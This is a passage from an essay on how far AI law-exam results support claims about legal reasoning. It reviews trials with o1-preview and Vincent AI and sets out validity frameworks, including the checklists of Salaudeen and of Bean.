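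A later trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), had upper-year law students complete six legal tasks with o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a tool that searches legal sources before it answers) or with no AI. Unlike GPT-4, both tools clearly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by about 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but also introduced some invented material, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

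The two trials match the exam results in one respect, since o1-preview does much better on exams than GPT-4 and also helped people more. The difference between o1-preview and Vincent AI lies in finding sources, which most law exams do not test. A firm choosing between the tools by exam grade alone would have overlooked that difference.

The amount of invented material that reaches a court depends on whether people check for it. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. Seeing fabrications may make students more careful, but careful students are also more likely to notice them. Of the students surveyed, 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

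### What validity researchers would ask of an exam study

Since 2025, several groups have proposed rules for connecting AI test scores to claims. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) first ask whether the claim concerns something people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in one textbook, or an abstract quality such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the test measured the same thing the claim is about, and whether the argument relies on an abstract quality to connect the two. The further the claim is from what the test measured, the stronger the evidence has to be.

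If an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is reasonable to infer that it can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, because the olympiad problems often use similar techniques. It is much less reasonable to infer that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* uses this example to warn policymakers against overgeneralising. Such inferences also matter legally, because the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models carry systemic risk.

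Salaudeen and colleagues check a claim against five kinds of validity. For the claim that an A+ in torts shows good legal reasoning, they would lead to questions like these:

| Kind of validity | Question for the torts grade |
|---|---|
| Content | Did the exam cover all the important parts of legal reasoning? |
| Criterion | Does the grade agree with a trusted measure, or predict later results such as work that a supervising lawyer accepts? |
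| Construct | Does the grade reflect legal reasoning and nothing else, such as recall or fluent prose? |
| External | Would the model do as well in other courses, countries and formats? |
| Consequential | What happens if schools, firms or courts act on the grade? |

They also object to throwing out a test because it can't support the most ambitious claim. Olympiad accuracy doesn't measure reasoning in general, but it can still support narrower claims. Likewise, GPT-4's grades on the Dutch national English exams are good evidence that it could pass reading exams of that kind, but poor evidence about its writing.

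Bean and colleagues offer more practical advice, in eight recommendations with a checklist for each. They wrote them for people who build tests of language models, but the exam studies can be held to them too:

| Recommendation | How the exam studies compare |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Choi and colleagues and de Winter moved between cheating and capability |
| Measure only that | De Winter separated ability from following instructions by giving grades before and after re-prompting |
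| Choose representative questions | Hargreaves used exams that colleagues volunteered |
| State the limits of reused material | The Delft mathematics study removed the figures and said so |
| Prepare for contamination | Delft re-ran its test on a newer paper, and Maryland used new exams |
| Report uncertainty | Delft repeated whole papers or single questions, while law schools mostly marked one script per course |
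| Analyse the errors | The Minnesota markers did this in detail |
| Justify the test as a measure of the claim | Rarely done for any claim beyond passing the course |

Many purpose-built tests are no better. Of the 445 papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used a statistical test or estimate of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review covered only conference papers, so it left out tests that AI companies release on their own.

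Bean and colleagues prefer newly written questions to old exams, because an old exam may be in the training data and gives researchers no control over its content. Law finals mostly avoid the training-data problem, but researchers still don't control the questions. A professor writes a final to grade students and has no reason to include, say, the same question in several wordings to see whether a model's answer changes.

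*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* suggests a statistical way to test the claim about legal reasoning. Researchers could give many models several law exams, legal reasoning tests in other formats and tests of unrelated skills. If the law scores correlated strongly with one another and less strongly with the unrelated tests, the exams would be measuring something specific to law. If they correlated just as strongly with the unrelated tests, an A+ in property would mostly reflect the model's general ability.

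*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) extends to AI marking the rules that testing experts already apply to human markers and older scoring software. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines 730 recommendations from 52 studies into one framework that runs from the design of a test to its publication. It leaves out tests of AI agents, for which good practice is only now emerging. Those tests could show whether exam skill carries over to long pieces of work.

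None of these proposals provides the missing evidence on whether exam grades extrapolate to legal practice. That would take a study that gave the same models both law finals and real legal work and checked whether the models with better grades also did better work. Epoch's comparison of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra suggests they might not. The study would also need new law graduates to do the same work under the same rules. Without them, nobody could tell whether a model that met 65% of a supervising lawyer's requirements was worse than a beginner or about as good.
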